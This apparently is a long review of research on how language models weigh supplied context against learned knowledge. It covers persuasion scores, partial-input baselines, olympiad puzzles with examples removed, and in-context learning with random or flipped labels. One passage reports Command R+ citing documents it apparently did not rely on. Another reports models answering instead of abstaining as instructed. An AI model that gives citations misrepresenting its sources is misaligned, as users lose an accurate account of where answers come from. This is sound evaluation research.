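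The audit is still a useful control. Of 141 one-sided replies set aside for a further experiment, at least 109 were to questions for which the model could recall neither answer. Models can evidently favor one answer without being able to recall it when asked, so a one-sided reply to conflicting documents is not enough to establish confirmation bias.

### Measuring influence that doesn't change the answer

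A count of changed answers misses smaller effects. A passage may make a false answer much more likely without making it the most likely one. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure such effects using the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. For a question q about a particular person, place or thing, the persuasion score of a context c is

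persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) ÷ p(a | q)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The term p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a with context c, and p(a | q) is its average probability over all the contexts in the test. The score is zero if these two distributions are the same.

The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score:

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) × persuasion(c, q) = I(C; A | q) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

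Here I is mutual information and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Susceptibility is therefore how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for Brazil's official language in two equally likely contexts. With the first, the model gives Portuguese a probability of 90% and French 10%. With the second, it gives them 60% and 40%. Portuguese is the most likely answer both times, so comparing only the top answers would show no effect. The average probabilities are 75% and 25%. Using natural logarithms, the persuasion scores are about 0.07 and 0.05, and the susceptibility is about 0.06. If one context always produced "Portuguese" and the other always "French", the susceptibility would be about 0.69.

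Du and colleagues calculated these scores for Pythia, a family of models with public training data, using 122 kinds of question. Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were almost always more persuasive than those that did not. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question. This suggests that familiarity makes an answer harder to change, though not in every case. The scores depend on which contexts the researchers choose, and Du and colleagues calculated them using only the probabilities for the first word or word fragment of the answer.

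The persuasion score also doesn't show the direction of a change, so a context that strengthens a correct answer can have the same score as one that weakens it. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) address this by measuring how far a context moves the model towards a chosen answer. In its simplest form, their score is that answer's probability with the context minus its probability without it. They found cases where a false statement made the answer it supported considerably more likely, even though the model's top answer was different.

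Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, reverse the procedure by starting from a finished answer and asking how much the context helps to predict it. They use perplexity, which for a single word is 1 divided by the probability that a model assigns to it. A surprising word has a high perplexity. If P_E is the average perplexity of the answer's words with an empty context and P_C is the average with the supplied context, then

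ConSens = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−r)) − 1, where r = log(P_E ÷ P_C)

With natural logarithms, this simplifies to (P_E − P_C) ÷ (P_E + P_C), which ranges from −1 to 1. The calculation leaves out words from the question and common function words such as "the".

One example is the answer "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist." A passage about Baker's work on proteins reduces the average perplexity of "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist" from about 3,978 to 186, which gives a score of 0.91. A passage about a footballer of the same name makes those words less likely and scores about −0.9. In one test, ChatGPT had written some answers with the relevant passage and others without it. A randomly chosen answer written with the passage would score higher than one written without it about 92% of the time.

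However, Vankov and colleagues calculated the perplexities with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that did not write the answers. A high score shows that the passage makes the answer more predictable to Llama. If ChatGPT had learned Baker's profession in training and had not used the passage, the same sentence would still score 0.91. ConSens is better evidence that a passage supports an answer than that the original model relied on it.

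### Changing the same fact several times

A single contradiction may be unusually plausible or implausible, and a model may match it by luck. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reduces both problems by replacing a key value in a document with a placeholder and filling it with several alternatives. For example, a question might ask when Mozart performed the Turkish March, with a different date in each version of the document. The benchmark asks the question once for each of three versions and averages the scores. A model that always gave the date it had learned would be right at most once.

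The benchmark has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese items. On the English items, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.0% and GPT-4.1 72.3%. The Qwen2.5 models got around 30% of items right in some of the three versions and wrong in others. A test with only one version would have counted each of those items as a success or a failure, depending on the value it used.

The placeholders make correct answers better evidence that the model read the documents, but a wrong answer still may not come from memory. The prompts also include distracting documents, and in the Mozart example GPT-4o gave a date from a document about a different performer. Some questions require the model to combine several documents or reason from them. GPT-4 models also lost marks for giving dates without the day.

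### What following the passage does and doesn't reveal

How often a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned depends partly on its training. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to T5's training data, where the correct answer was the one in the passage. On questions from the original training set, the memorisation ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. This shows that the model had learned to defer to passages rather than forgotten the original answers. Developers of modern assistants also train them to follow users' instructions, which may have a similar effect.

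The prompt matters too. Xie and colleagues told their models to answer from the evidence provided, so a model that answers from the passage may only be following that instruction. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the right behaviour depends on the task, since a summary should stay faithful to an article while a critique of it may require outside knowledge. Rejecting a passage can also be reasonable. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data.

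A bigger problem is that conflict tests do not show what a model does when the passage agrees with what it learned. One model might always copy the answer from the passage, while another answers from its weights unless the passage disagrees. Both would answer "Germany" with the original passage and "Taiwan" with the edited one. The memorisation ratio would be zero for both, even though the second model normally answers from memory. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model that rejects an absurd passage may still rely on a sensible one.

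A citation does not show that a model relied on the cited passage, because the model may attach it to an answer from its weights. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls this post-rationalisation and tests for it in Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. The researchers took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents. A phrase alone is not evidence for an answer, so the model should not cite a document merely because the phrase was added to it.

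When the phrase appeared again in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, and in 57% if the model had previously classified it as relevant but not cited it. These results suggest that the model often chooses citations by matching words and topics. It can do this because it first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them.

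This is indirect evidence that the answers themselves came from memory. But the document that originally supported the phrase apparently remained in the prompt, so the model may have taken its answer from that document and also cited the altered one.

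## What does it mean when a model still answers after the context is removed?

An edited passage can show which source a model follows when two sources disagree. A simpler test is to remove the passage, or another part of the input that should be necessary, and count the answers that are still correct. Researchers used this test several years before ChatGPT, mainly to find flaws in their datasets.

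Much of the early work studied textual inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, the premises are image captions, and online workers wrote hypotheses to fit each label.

A partial-input baseline for SNLI is a new model that researchers train and test on the hypotheses alone. If the hypotheses didn't reveal the labels, it would be right about a third of the time. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber trained one that was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a model that received both sentences. It could guess many labels from the wording of the hypotheses. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues recount in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness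 to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) that workers often used words such as "no", "sleeping" and "cat" when they wrote contradictions.

Models can also find some answers in reading-comprehension tests without seeing the full question. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained models to find answers in passages, then deleted the questions from the test. On Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia text, the score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 73.5 to 32.7. With only the first word of each question, it was 50.3. A passage may mention only one person, so "who" can be enough. They also wrote a simple program that chose the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on. It reached over 40% of the models' normal scores on four of the five datasets.

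Such scores can be misleading. In their tests on SQuAD 2.0, the models scored 22.8 when given only the first word of the question and 49.5 when given no question. The dataset includes unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is to give no answer, and the models did better on these when the question was missing.

### What a missing input can and can't reveal

A high score from a partial-input baseline shows that a dataset contains unintended clues. Feng and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't show the dataset is free of them, because some clues appear only when both parts of the input are present. To demonstrate this, they proposed adding a code letter to the premise and hypothesis of each example. If the premise has A, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. If the premise has C or E, the same three letters stand for different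 labels. Each letter occurs equally often with every label, so a model that receives only one sentence can't do better than chance, but a model that receives both could label every example correctly by learning the code.

They found a milder version of this in SNLI itself. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one case, adding "camera" was enough for the model to classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. Similar training examples had children smiling at cameras. The guess is reasonable, but it isn't the inference the test is meant to measure.

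A high partial-input baseline also does not show that models trained on the full input ignore part of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by editing the context. They chose examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed and left the hypothesis alone. For example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicted the original premise, which put her in a green field. The new premise put her on an ox in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true.

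A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same label after the premise was edited. The model trained on both sentences gave the new correct label about 73% of the time on 300 edited SNLI examples and about 75% of the time on 300 examples from a related task. The word-counting model was right only 16% and 24% of the time. The full model was much weaker when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment, and was right in only 42% of those cases. So it usually used the premise, even though it often didn't need to.

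Another option is to test the model trained on complete inputs on incomplete ones, as Sen and Saffari did. Elazar and colleagues object that the result is ambiguous. If the answer stays the same, the model may have been ignoring the missing part, or it may be behaving unpredictably on an input unlike anything in its training. The same doubt applies when researchers remove context from a modern language model's prompt, though less strongly for factual questions, which people often ask without a passage.

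Elazar and colleagues keep the input complete by replacing the premise with one from another randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences should nearly always be labeled neutral, so the researchers count how often the model changes its answer when its original label was not neutral. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, models changed their answers only 47–82% of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, they changed them at least 97% of the time. Partial-input models did well on both datasets, so their high scores were a poor guide to what the full models did. For GPT-3 on MNLI, the rate fell from 93% with no solved examples in the prompt to 62% with nine, even as accuracy improved.

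This test can miss shortcuts too. A model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would pass easily, because randomly paired sentences rarely do.

### Puzzles in languages the model shouldn't know

Puzzles from linguistics olympiads, competitions for school students, offer a cleaner test. A typical puzzle gives some sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, then asks the solver to translate new ones. The examples contain everything needed to solve the puzzle, so a model that still succeeds without them must have another source of information.

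LINGOLY, a 2024 benchmark, has 1,133 problems from 90 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, according to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025). It tests models with and without the essential context, which is the puzzle's own examples, and reports the gain. Subtracting the score without context is meant to remove answers that come from memory, but the result can understate or overstate what a model can work out from the examples. A model that knows Welsh may also be able to work out a Welsh puzzle from the examples, but it gets no credit for that. Another model may know too few Welsh words to answer unaided but enough to make the puzzle easy once it has the examples. The whole improvement then counts as an effect of the context.

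Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues (2024), in *Linguini*, made the same comparison on 894 questions from the international olympiad. Claude 3 Opus, the best model at the time, scored 24.05% with the context and 1.23% without it. None of the 13 models scored much above 2% without it. Sánchez and colleagues inferred that the models had probably not trained on these languages or puzzles. That inference is weak for the puzzles, because a model may recall a published solution only when it has the puzzle's text as a cue, and removing the context removes that text.

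In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) keep the puzzle complete but try to make the model's knowledge of the language useless. They remove the language's name and replace the letters in its words, using rules that specialists wrote for each puzzle to preserve the pattern the solver has to find. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. Swapping letters at random would destroy this pattern, so the rules keep each pair of vowels together and swap whole pairs.

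The benchmark has up to six rewritten versions of each of 82 puzzles. The best models scored about 59% on the originals and at most 48% on the rewritten versions. The rewriting seems to block recall. With the essential context removed, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, for instance by translating "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh, but only 2% of the rewritten ones. Scores also fell on puzzles from 2025 that the olympiad had not yet published, so memorised solutions can't explain the whole drop, and knowledge of the languages probably explains much of it.

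Some of the models' 11-point drop may come from the strange spelling in the rewritten puzzles, which probably made them harder for people to work with. When Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people either an original or a rewritten puzzle, performance was 5.7% lower on the rewritten ones. The human trial used six of the easier puzzles, so its result can't simply be subtracted from the models' drop.

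*SynthWorlds* applies a similar idea to facts. It has two collections of documents with the same structure, one about the real world and one about an invented world where what a model already knows doesn't help.

### Removing one example at a time

Removing all the examples leaves hardly any puzzle to solve. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) instead remove a single example and try to identify in advance which questions depend on it. They used 53 puzzles from the UK olympiad in 52 languages, with 6 to 38 examples each.

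Their method starts with a coverage matrix, which records where each word occurs:

F_ij = 1 if example j contains word i, and 0 otherwise

One of the puzzles is about Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist texts, and has six examples. This is a small part of its matrix:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nisīdati ("sits down") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
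| samano ("philosopher") | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hoti ("is") | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| they | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A word with a total of 1 disappears from the examples if someone deletes the one that contains it. The Question Damage Score of an example counts the questions that this would affect:

D_Q(j) = number of questions that need at least one word found only in example j

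A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. Majmudar and Filatova call a puzzle robust if every example in it scores zero, and fragile if any example scores above zero. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 are fragile.

They made two new versions of each puzzle, one with a random example deleted and the other with the highest-scoring example deleted. In the Pali puzzle, they singled out example 3, *samano tathāgato hoti* ("The philosopher is enlightened"), because it is the only one with *hoti*. Two of the questions, translating *rājo gāmassa devo hoti* and putting "The meaning of the world is god" into Pali, should be unanswerable without it.

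The Pali puzzle also shows how rough the score is. *Hoti* still appears in the first of those questions, and a solver who works out "king", "village's" and "god" from the rest of the puzzle can guess that the remaining word means "is", then use it in the other answer. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.88 on this puzzle both with and without the example. That presumably means it got seven of the eight questions right, including at least one of the two supposedly unanswerable ones. It could have done that without any prior knowledge of Pali.

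Matching whole words can also exaggerate the damage because it ignores related forms of a word. No Pali word occurs twice in exactly the same form in the six examples, so the method treats every word as irreplaceable. But *samano* is easy to reconstruct from *samane* ("philosophers") in example 4 and the *-o* ending of other subjects. Matching can also miss damage, for instance when only one example shows a certain word order but all its words occur elsewhere. By the published definition, example 1 should score higher than example 3, because example 1 is the only source of words that appear in at least four questions or their answers. Either the illustration or the program seems to depart from that definition.

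### What the models did with the damaged puzzles

Majmudar and Filatova told three models to use only the information in the puzzle and to write "N/A" for any question they could not answer from it. Each model had one attempt at each version. These are the average percentages of exactly correct answers, with abstentions counted as wrong:

| Model | Complete puzzle | Random deletion | Targeted deletion |
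|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3 | 24.1 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0 | 69.7 | 66.2 |

The drops after targeted deletion are small, and only Gemini's is statistically significant. Small drops are to be expected, though, because most questions in a puzzle don't depend on the missing example. If a deletion affects two questions out of eight, the score can fall by at most 25 points even when the model relies entirely on the examples. With no examples at all, the three models averaged 17.3%, 15.1% and 27.0%, far more than the models in *Linguini* scored two years earlier. Those were different puzzles, but it is clearly no longer safe to assume that a model will score near zero without context.

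The models rarely abstained. Counting missing outputs as abstentions, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2 of the 106 damaged puzzles, Gemini on 6 and Claude on 30. Many of these abstentions were unrelated to the deletion. GPT-5.4 had also abstained on the same puzzle when it was complete, and only two of Gemini's abstentions were new.

Claude's figures are mostly noise, although they look more like a response to the missing information. It abstained on 13 complete puzzles and on 15 after targeted deletion. Only four puzzles were in both groups, so after the deletion it declined 11 puzzles that it had attempted when they were complete, and attempted nine that it had declined. Random deletion produced almost the same pattern, with 10 new abstentions and eight reversals. The published counts are also per puzzle, so they may not show cases where a model wrote "N/A" only for the damaged question and answered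 the others.

Even so, with no examples at all, GPT-5.4 abstained on only 10 of the 53 puzzles, Claude on 4 and Gemini on none. Models that reliably followed the instruction would have abstained far more often. The fact that a model answers is therefore no evidence that it has enough information.

### Can a model do better on a puzzle it judges unsolvable?

Because word matching is so approximate, Majmudar and Filatova added a second check. They showed each model the original puzzle with its answers, then a damaged version, and asked whether the answers were still valid. Gemini's responses matched the damage score most closely. It labeled 33 of the 46 fragile puzzles and one of the seven robust ones unsolvable after targeted deletion.

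They then compared these verdicts with Gemini's own attempts. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original, and for 7 of these it scored better. Its score on the Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after they removed an example it had judged critical. On the puzzle in Karelian, a relative of Finnish, its score rose from 31% to 54% after a random deletion. Majmudar and Filatova argue that these results are hard to explain if Gemini was working out its answers from the examples.

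The seven improvements are weaker evidence than they seem. A deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions, and the model may have done better on the others by chance. It attempted each version only once, so we can't tell how much its score varies from run to run. The drops in score suggest that it varies a lot. Gemini's score on the puzzle about Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, fell from 100% to 60% after a deletion that it had labeled harmless. If scores can drop by 40 points when nothing essential is missing, a rise of 20 points could also be chance.

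Of the 14 ties, one is at zero and others are at low scores, such as 17% and 29%, where Gemini may have failed the damaged questions in both versions. An equal score also doesn't mean that the answers were the same. The 21 cases also need to be compared with the rest. Of the 34 puzzles that Gemini judged unsolvable after targeted deletion, its score stayed the same or rose on 18 and fell on 16.

Perfect scores after the deletion are the most informative, because the model must have answered the damaged questions too. Gemini got everything right on the Welsh, Swedish and Estonian puzzles after targeted deletion. All three languages have a great deal of text online, so Gemini could well have filled the gap from its parametric knowledge. It may also have remembered the published solutions, or worked out the missing words from what was left. Majmudar and Filatova say their method can't distinguish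 between these explanations. It can identify puzzles for closer study, and would do so much more reliably with scores for each damaged question, averaged over several attempts.

### A closed-book control across languages

In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) use removal only as a check, in a study of how much worse models answer questions about an article when it is in another language. They gave models the same articles in 18 languages and asked the same questions, always in English. To find out how much the models needed the articles, they also asked some of the questions without them. G(m, i, l) is the gain for model *m* on question *i* from an article in language *l*.

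The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. Without an article, the average was 0.285. An English article added 0.147, a Portuguese one 0.087, and one in Fon, a language of Benin, only 0.006. The average without an article was therefore about two-thirds of the average with an English one.

Da Silva and Eicher note that a correct answer without the text could come from general knowledge, a plausible inference, a clue in the question or coincidence, so they explicitly do not conclude that the models had memorised the articles. The articles come from the Jehovah's Witnesses' online library, so familiarity with the Bible might help a lot. A vague answer can also earn partial credit because it shares several words with the correct one.

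They also acknowledge that the control was small. It covered 36 questions and four of the five models, and they report no confidence intervals. The article wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. The model was told to use only the text when it had the article, and to use prior knowledge and its best judgment when it didn't. The randomness setting also differed. These changes could account for part of the measured gain.

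Da Silva and Eicher do read one result more strongly. They take the smaller gains in languages such as Fon as a sign that models extract less from those articles, and argue that prior knowledge can't explain the difference because the closed-book score is the same for every language. That is reasonable, but the control adds little to it. Subtracting the same number from every language's score leaves the differences between languages unchanged:

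G(m, i, English) − G(m, i, Fon) = score with the English article − score with the Fon article

The closed-book score provides a baseline for each language. The models averaged about 0.29 with a Fon article and almost the same without one, so the 0.29 doesn't show that they partly understood Fon.

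## Do models learn from the examples in a prompt, or do the examples only tell them what is wanted?

Solved examples are another part of the context that researchers can add, corrupt or remove. When they raise a model's score, researchers call the effect in-context learning, although the model's weights stay the same. The model may have learned the task from the examples, or it may already have been able to do the task and used the examples only to identify which task to do and how to answer.

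Suppose a prompt for classifying film reviews begins with "A dull, endless film. Label: negative" and "I laughed throughout. Label: positive". A model trained on huge numbers of reviews probably doesn't need these two examples to learn what a negative review looks like. But it may still need them to establish that the user wants a verdict rather than a plot summary, and that the verdict should be "negative" rather than "bad" or "two stars".

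Examples can convey at least five kinds of information, and researchers have ways to corrupt each one while keeping most of the others:

| What the examples convey | How to corrupt it |
|---|---|
| Answer format | Give the inputs without labels, or the labels without inputs |
| Set of possible labels | Replace the labels with random English words |
| Kind of input | Replace the inputs with unrelated sentences |
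| Rule linking input to answer | Give the inputs random or wrong labels |
| Method of solution | Replace the steps with invalid reasoning |

### Random labels that barely hurt

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested everything in this table except the method of solution. They used six models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt normally had 16 examples, with either the correct labels or labels drawn at random from the possible ones.

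Random labels lowered the average score by only 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and the models usually still did better than with no examples. If the models had been learning the rule from the examples, random labels should have lowered the scores much more. Min and colleagues inferred that the models already had the rule from their training.

Random labels are sometimes right by chance, about half the time in a task with two labels, so the researchers also tried labels that were always wrong. On classification, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored nearly 10 points lower with these than with correct labels, but still better than with no examples. On multiple choice, it kept 97% of the improvement that correct examples gave.

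Corrupting the other kinds of information usually did more damage. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered most scores by 3–16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5–16 points with the direct method, which chooses the label that is most probable after the input. It lowered them by at most 2 points with the channel method, which chooses the label that makes the input most probable, so the model never has to produce a label. Examples with only inputs or only labels were about as bad as no examples, or worse.

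The format mattered most for MetaICL, a small model with extra training on prompts that contain examples. On classification, unrelated sentences with random labels improved its performance 95% as much as real examples did. Min and colleagues suspect that the extra training encouraged the model to use simple features such as the format and to ignore the rest.

These results suggest that a model's score without examples can understate its ability. If meaningless pairs of sentences and labels can produce most of the gain from examples, the model could already do much of the task.

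### Why later studies found that labels matter

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages hid large differences between tasks. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels was as much as 80 points higher than with entirely wrong ones. To measure such effects, they fitted a straight line to the scores:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × percentage of examples with correct labels

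The slope β₁ measures sensitivity to labels. It was 0.309 across 17 classification datasets in the paper's set-up, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower performance by about 31 points. For individual datasets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

They also calculated how much of the gain from examples depends on correct labels:

label effect ratio = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) ÷ (score with correct labels − score without examples)

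If a model scores 80 with correct labels, 70 with random labels and 60 without examples, the ratio is 0.5, meaning that half the gain from the examples disappears when the labels are random. The ratio makes sense only if the examples improve the score.

Some of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from the method, because the channel method made models less sensitive to labels than the direct method did. The choice of tasks also matters. Yoo and colleagues found that on tasks where sensitivity was low, the model generally did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower its performance much.

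Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, add that the original study included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters and mostly used 16 examples. They found that random labels do more harm in larger models and with more examples. Min and colleagues had varied the number of examples only in models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, where the gap between correct and random labels stayed small.

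As with contradictory passages, counting answers can miss changes in their probabilities. Kossen and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the correct label, which is −0.05 for a probability of 95% and −0.51 for 60%. Llama 2 70B did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Its average fell by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics, but by only 0.04 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

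So the original result was probably correct for many of the models and tasks that Min and colleagues tested, but it doesn't hold for language models in general.

### Recognising a task and learning one

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways examples can help. In task recognition, the examples show the model which familiar task it faces, and the model then applies what it learned in training. In task learning, the model learns a new link between inputs and labels from the examples. Examples with ordinary, correct labels allow both.

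They gave the examples random labels to isolate recognition. To isolate learning, they removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with numbers. "Negative" might be 0 in one prompt and 1 in the next, so the model couldn't benefit from existing associations with the numbers. They tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets.

With random labels, even the smallest, 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples. Using larger models or more examples hardly raised the score. With numbers as labels, small models did poorly however many examples they received, but large models improved steadily as they received more. With 16 examples, the largest version of GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, another family of language models, did as well with numbers as with the ordinary labels.

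This is good evidence that large models use the labels, but weaker evidence that they learn new tasks, because a model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to work out which number stands for which. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be mapping the examples onto concepts from their training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Scores with numbers as labels rose more slowly on textual inference, which is harder than judging reviews.

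Random labels don't test recognition alone, because a capable model might detect that the labels are random and imitate the randomness, as Kossen and colleagues note. Its score would then fall because it had learned something from the examples. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that recognition and learning compete during training, and that models use examples less well when this competition is stronger.

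### Flipped labels

A harder test is to swap the labels, so that every good review in the examples is labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive". This creates a knowledge conflict between the examples and what the model learned about these words in training. Wei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using six tasks with two labels each and usually 16 examples per label. They graded answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero.

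The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the swapped label most of the time. Smaller models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, and their scores changed little. None of the original GPT-3 models, including the largest, scored below chance.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, also affected the results. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% with flipped labels, while its instruction-tuned versions never scored clearly below chance. Yet the tuned versions did better than the originals when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". Tuning had made them better at learning a rule from examples but less likely to follow one that contradicted the ordinary meaning of words. A model that does not follow flipped labels may therefore still be able to learn from examples.

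Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in training. Kossen and colleagues dispute this. In their tests, models predicted flipped labels better than chance but were less certain of them than of the usual labels. This gap levelled off as examples were added, and it had not closed when the prompt ran out of space. The two findings are compatible, because enough examples can change which answer is most probable without removing the influence of earlier training. Counting answers shows only the change in the most probable answer.

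Kossen and colleagues found another difference from ordinary learning. When they swapped the labels halfway through a list of examples, models tended to follow whichever rule came last. An ideal learner would give the two rules equal weight, because each had the same number of examples.

### Rules that the model can't already know

A more convincing test of learning uses a rule that can't have been in the training data. Kossen and colleagues asked models to identify who had written each of a set of private messages between two of their paper's authors. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and accuracy rose with more examples. The models may have known in general how writing styles differ, but they had to learn these two people's habits from the prompt. This rules out the strong claim that models never learn anything new from examples.

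In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) ran a much larger experiment with artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of zeros, or checking whether a sequence of moves leads out of a maze. Four models, including GPT-4o, each made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 examples in the prompt.

Average accuracy peaked at 50–100 examples, far more than most prompts contain. With that many examples, replacing the task description with random words gave nearly the same accuracy. But older and much simpler methods, such as decision trees, beat the models' average on half of the tasks, and average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31 points.

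Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. De Wynter adapts one from learning theory, in which a learner has learned a task if

Pr[error on new cases ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The condition must hold even if the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. Suppose all the example strings were short and all the test strings were long. A model that had learned to count zeros would still do well, but one that had learned a pattern in short strings might not.

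The models' accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked for chain of thought. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. The definition is demanding, since ordinary machine-learning systems also tend to get worse on unfamiliar cases. The experiment also left out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

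Other work falls between the two extremes. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, found that, in their mathematical model, examples do more to identify a task than to teach it. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorised text but doesn't amount to a general symbolic algorithm.

### Worked examples with bad reasoning

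Worked examples may also teach a model how to solve a problem. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) tested this with older models, using examples whose reasoning had all been rewritten by hand. The new steps followed on from one another and ended in an answer, but did not logically lead to it. If models learned their method from the examples, these steps should have taught them to reason badly.

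*Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) sums up earlier work as showing that invalid examples have little effect. But Min and colleagues describe experiments by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh in which reasoning taken from a different example lowered scores significantly, while errors such as wrong equations lowered them less than expected.

A plausible explanation is that a worked example mainly prompts the model to write out relevant steps, using a method it already has. The example would then elicit an ability rather than teach one. This fits a preliminary result in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, where worked examples gave the original GPT-3 little advantage over examples with answers alone. That model had no instruction tuning and may have had less ability to elicit. A model might still need to be shown a valid method for an unfamiliar kind of problem, even if it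 doesn't need one for problems it can already solve.

Correct reasoning isn't enough to make an example useful either. In an experiment described in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), researchers added distractions to example logic problems and shuffled their premises, but kept the correct reasoning and answers. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5-14B's score fell by 9.3% and the larger Qwen2.5-72B's fell by 4.9%. Stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their original scores.

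### Zero gains and a scoring flaw

Worked examples no longer raise the mathematics scores of many newer models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the harder MATH dataset. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

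They first found a flaw in widely used scoring programs for GSM8K, which took the last number in a reply as the answer. If a model correctly put 18 in the box, then added that the job would take 3 days, the program would take 3 as the answer and mark it wrong. Examples made this less likely because they showed models how to end their replies, so part of the apparent gain from examples came from fewer correct answers being marked wrong.

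When the researchers changed the program to read the number in the box, the scores without examples rose above all the others. That comparison was unfair because they had corrected only the scores without examples. They then corrected the scores in every condition and tried several ways of choosing eight examples. In most cases, the examples made no difference or lowered the score.

Examples still helped some weaker models. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B all improved significantly, even with the corrected scoring. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did best without examples, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned the reasoning patterns that worked examples used to supply.

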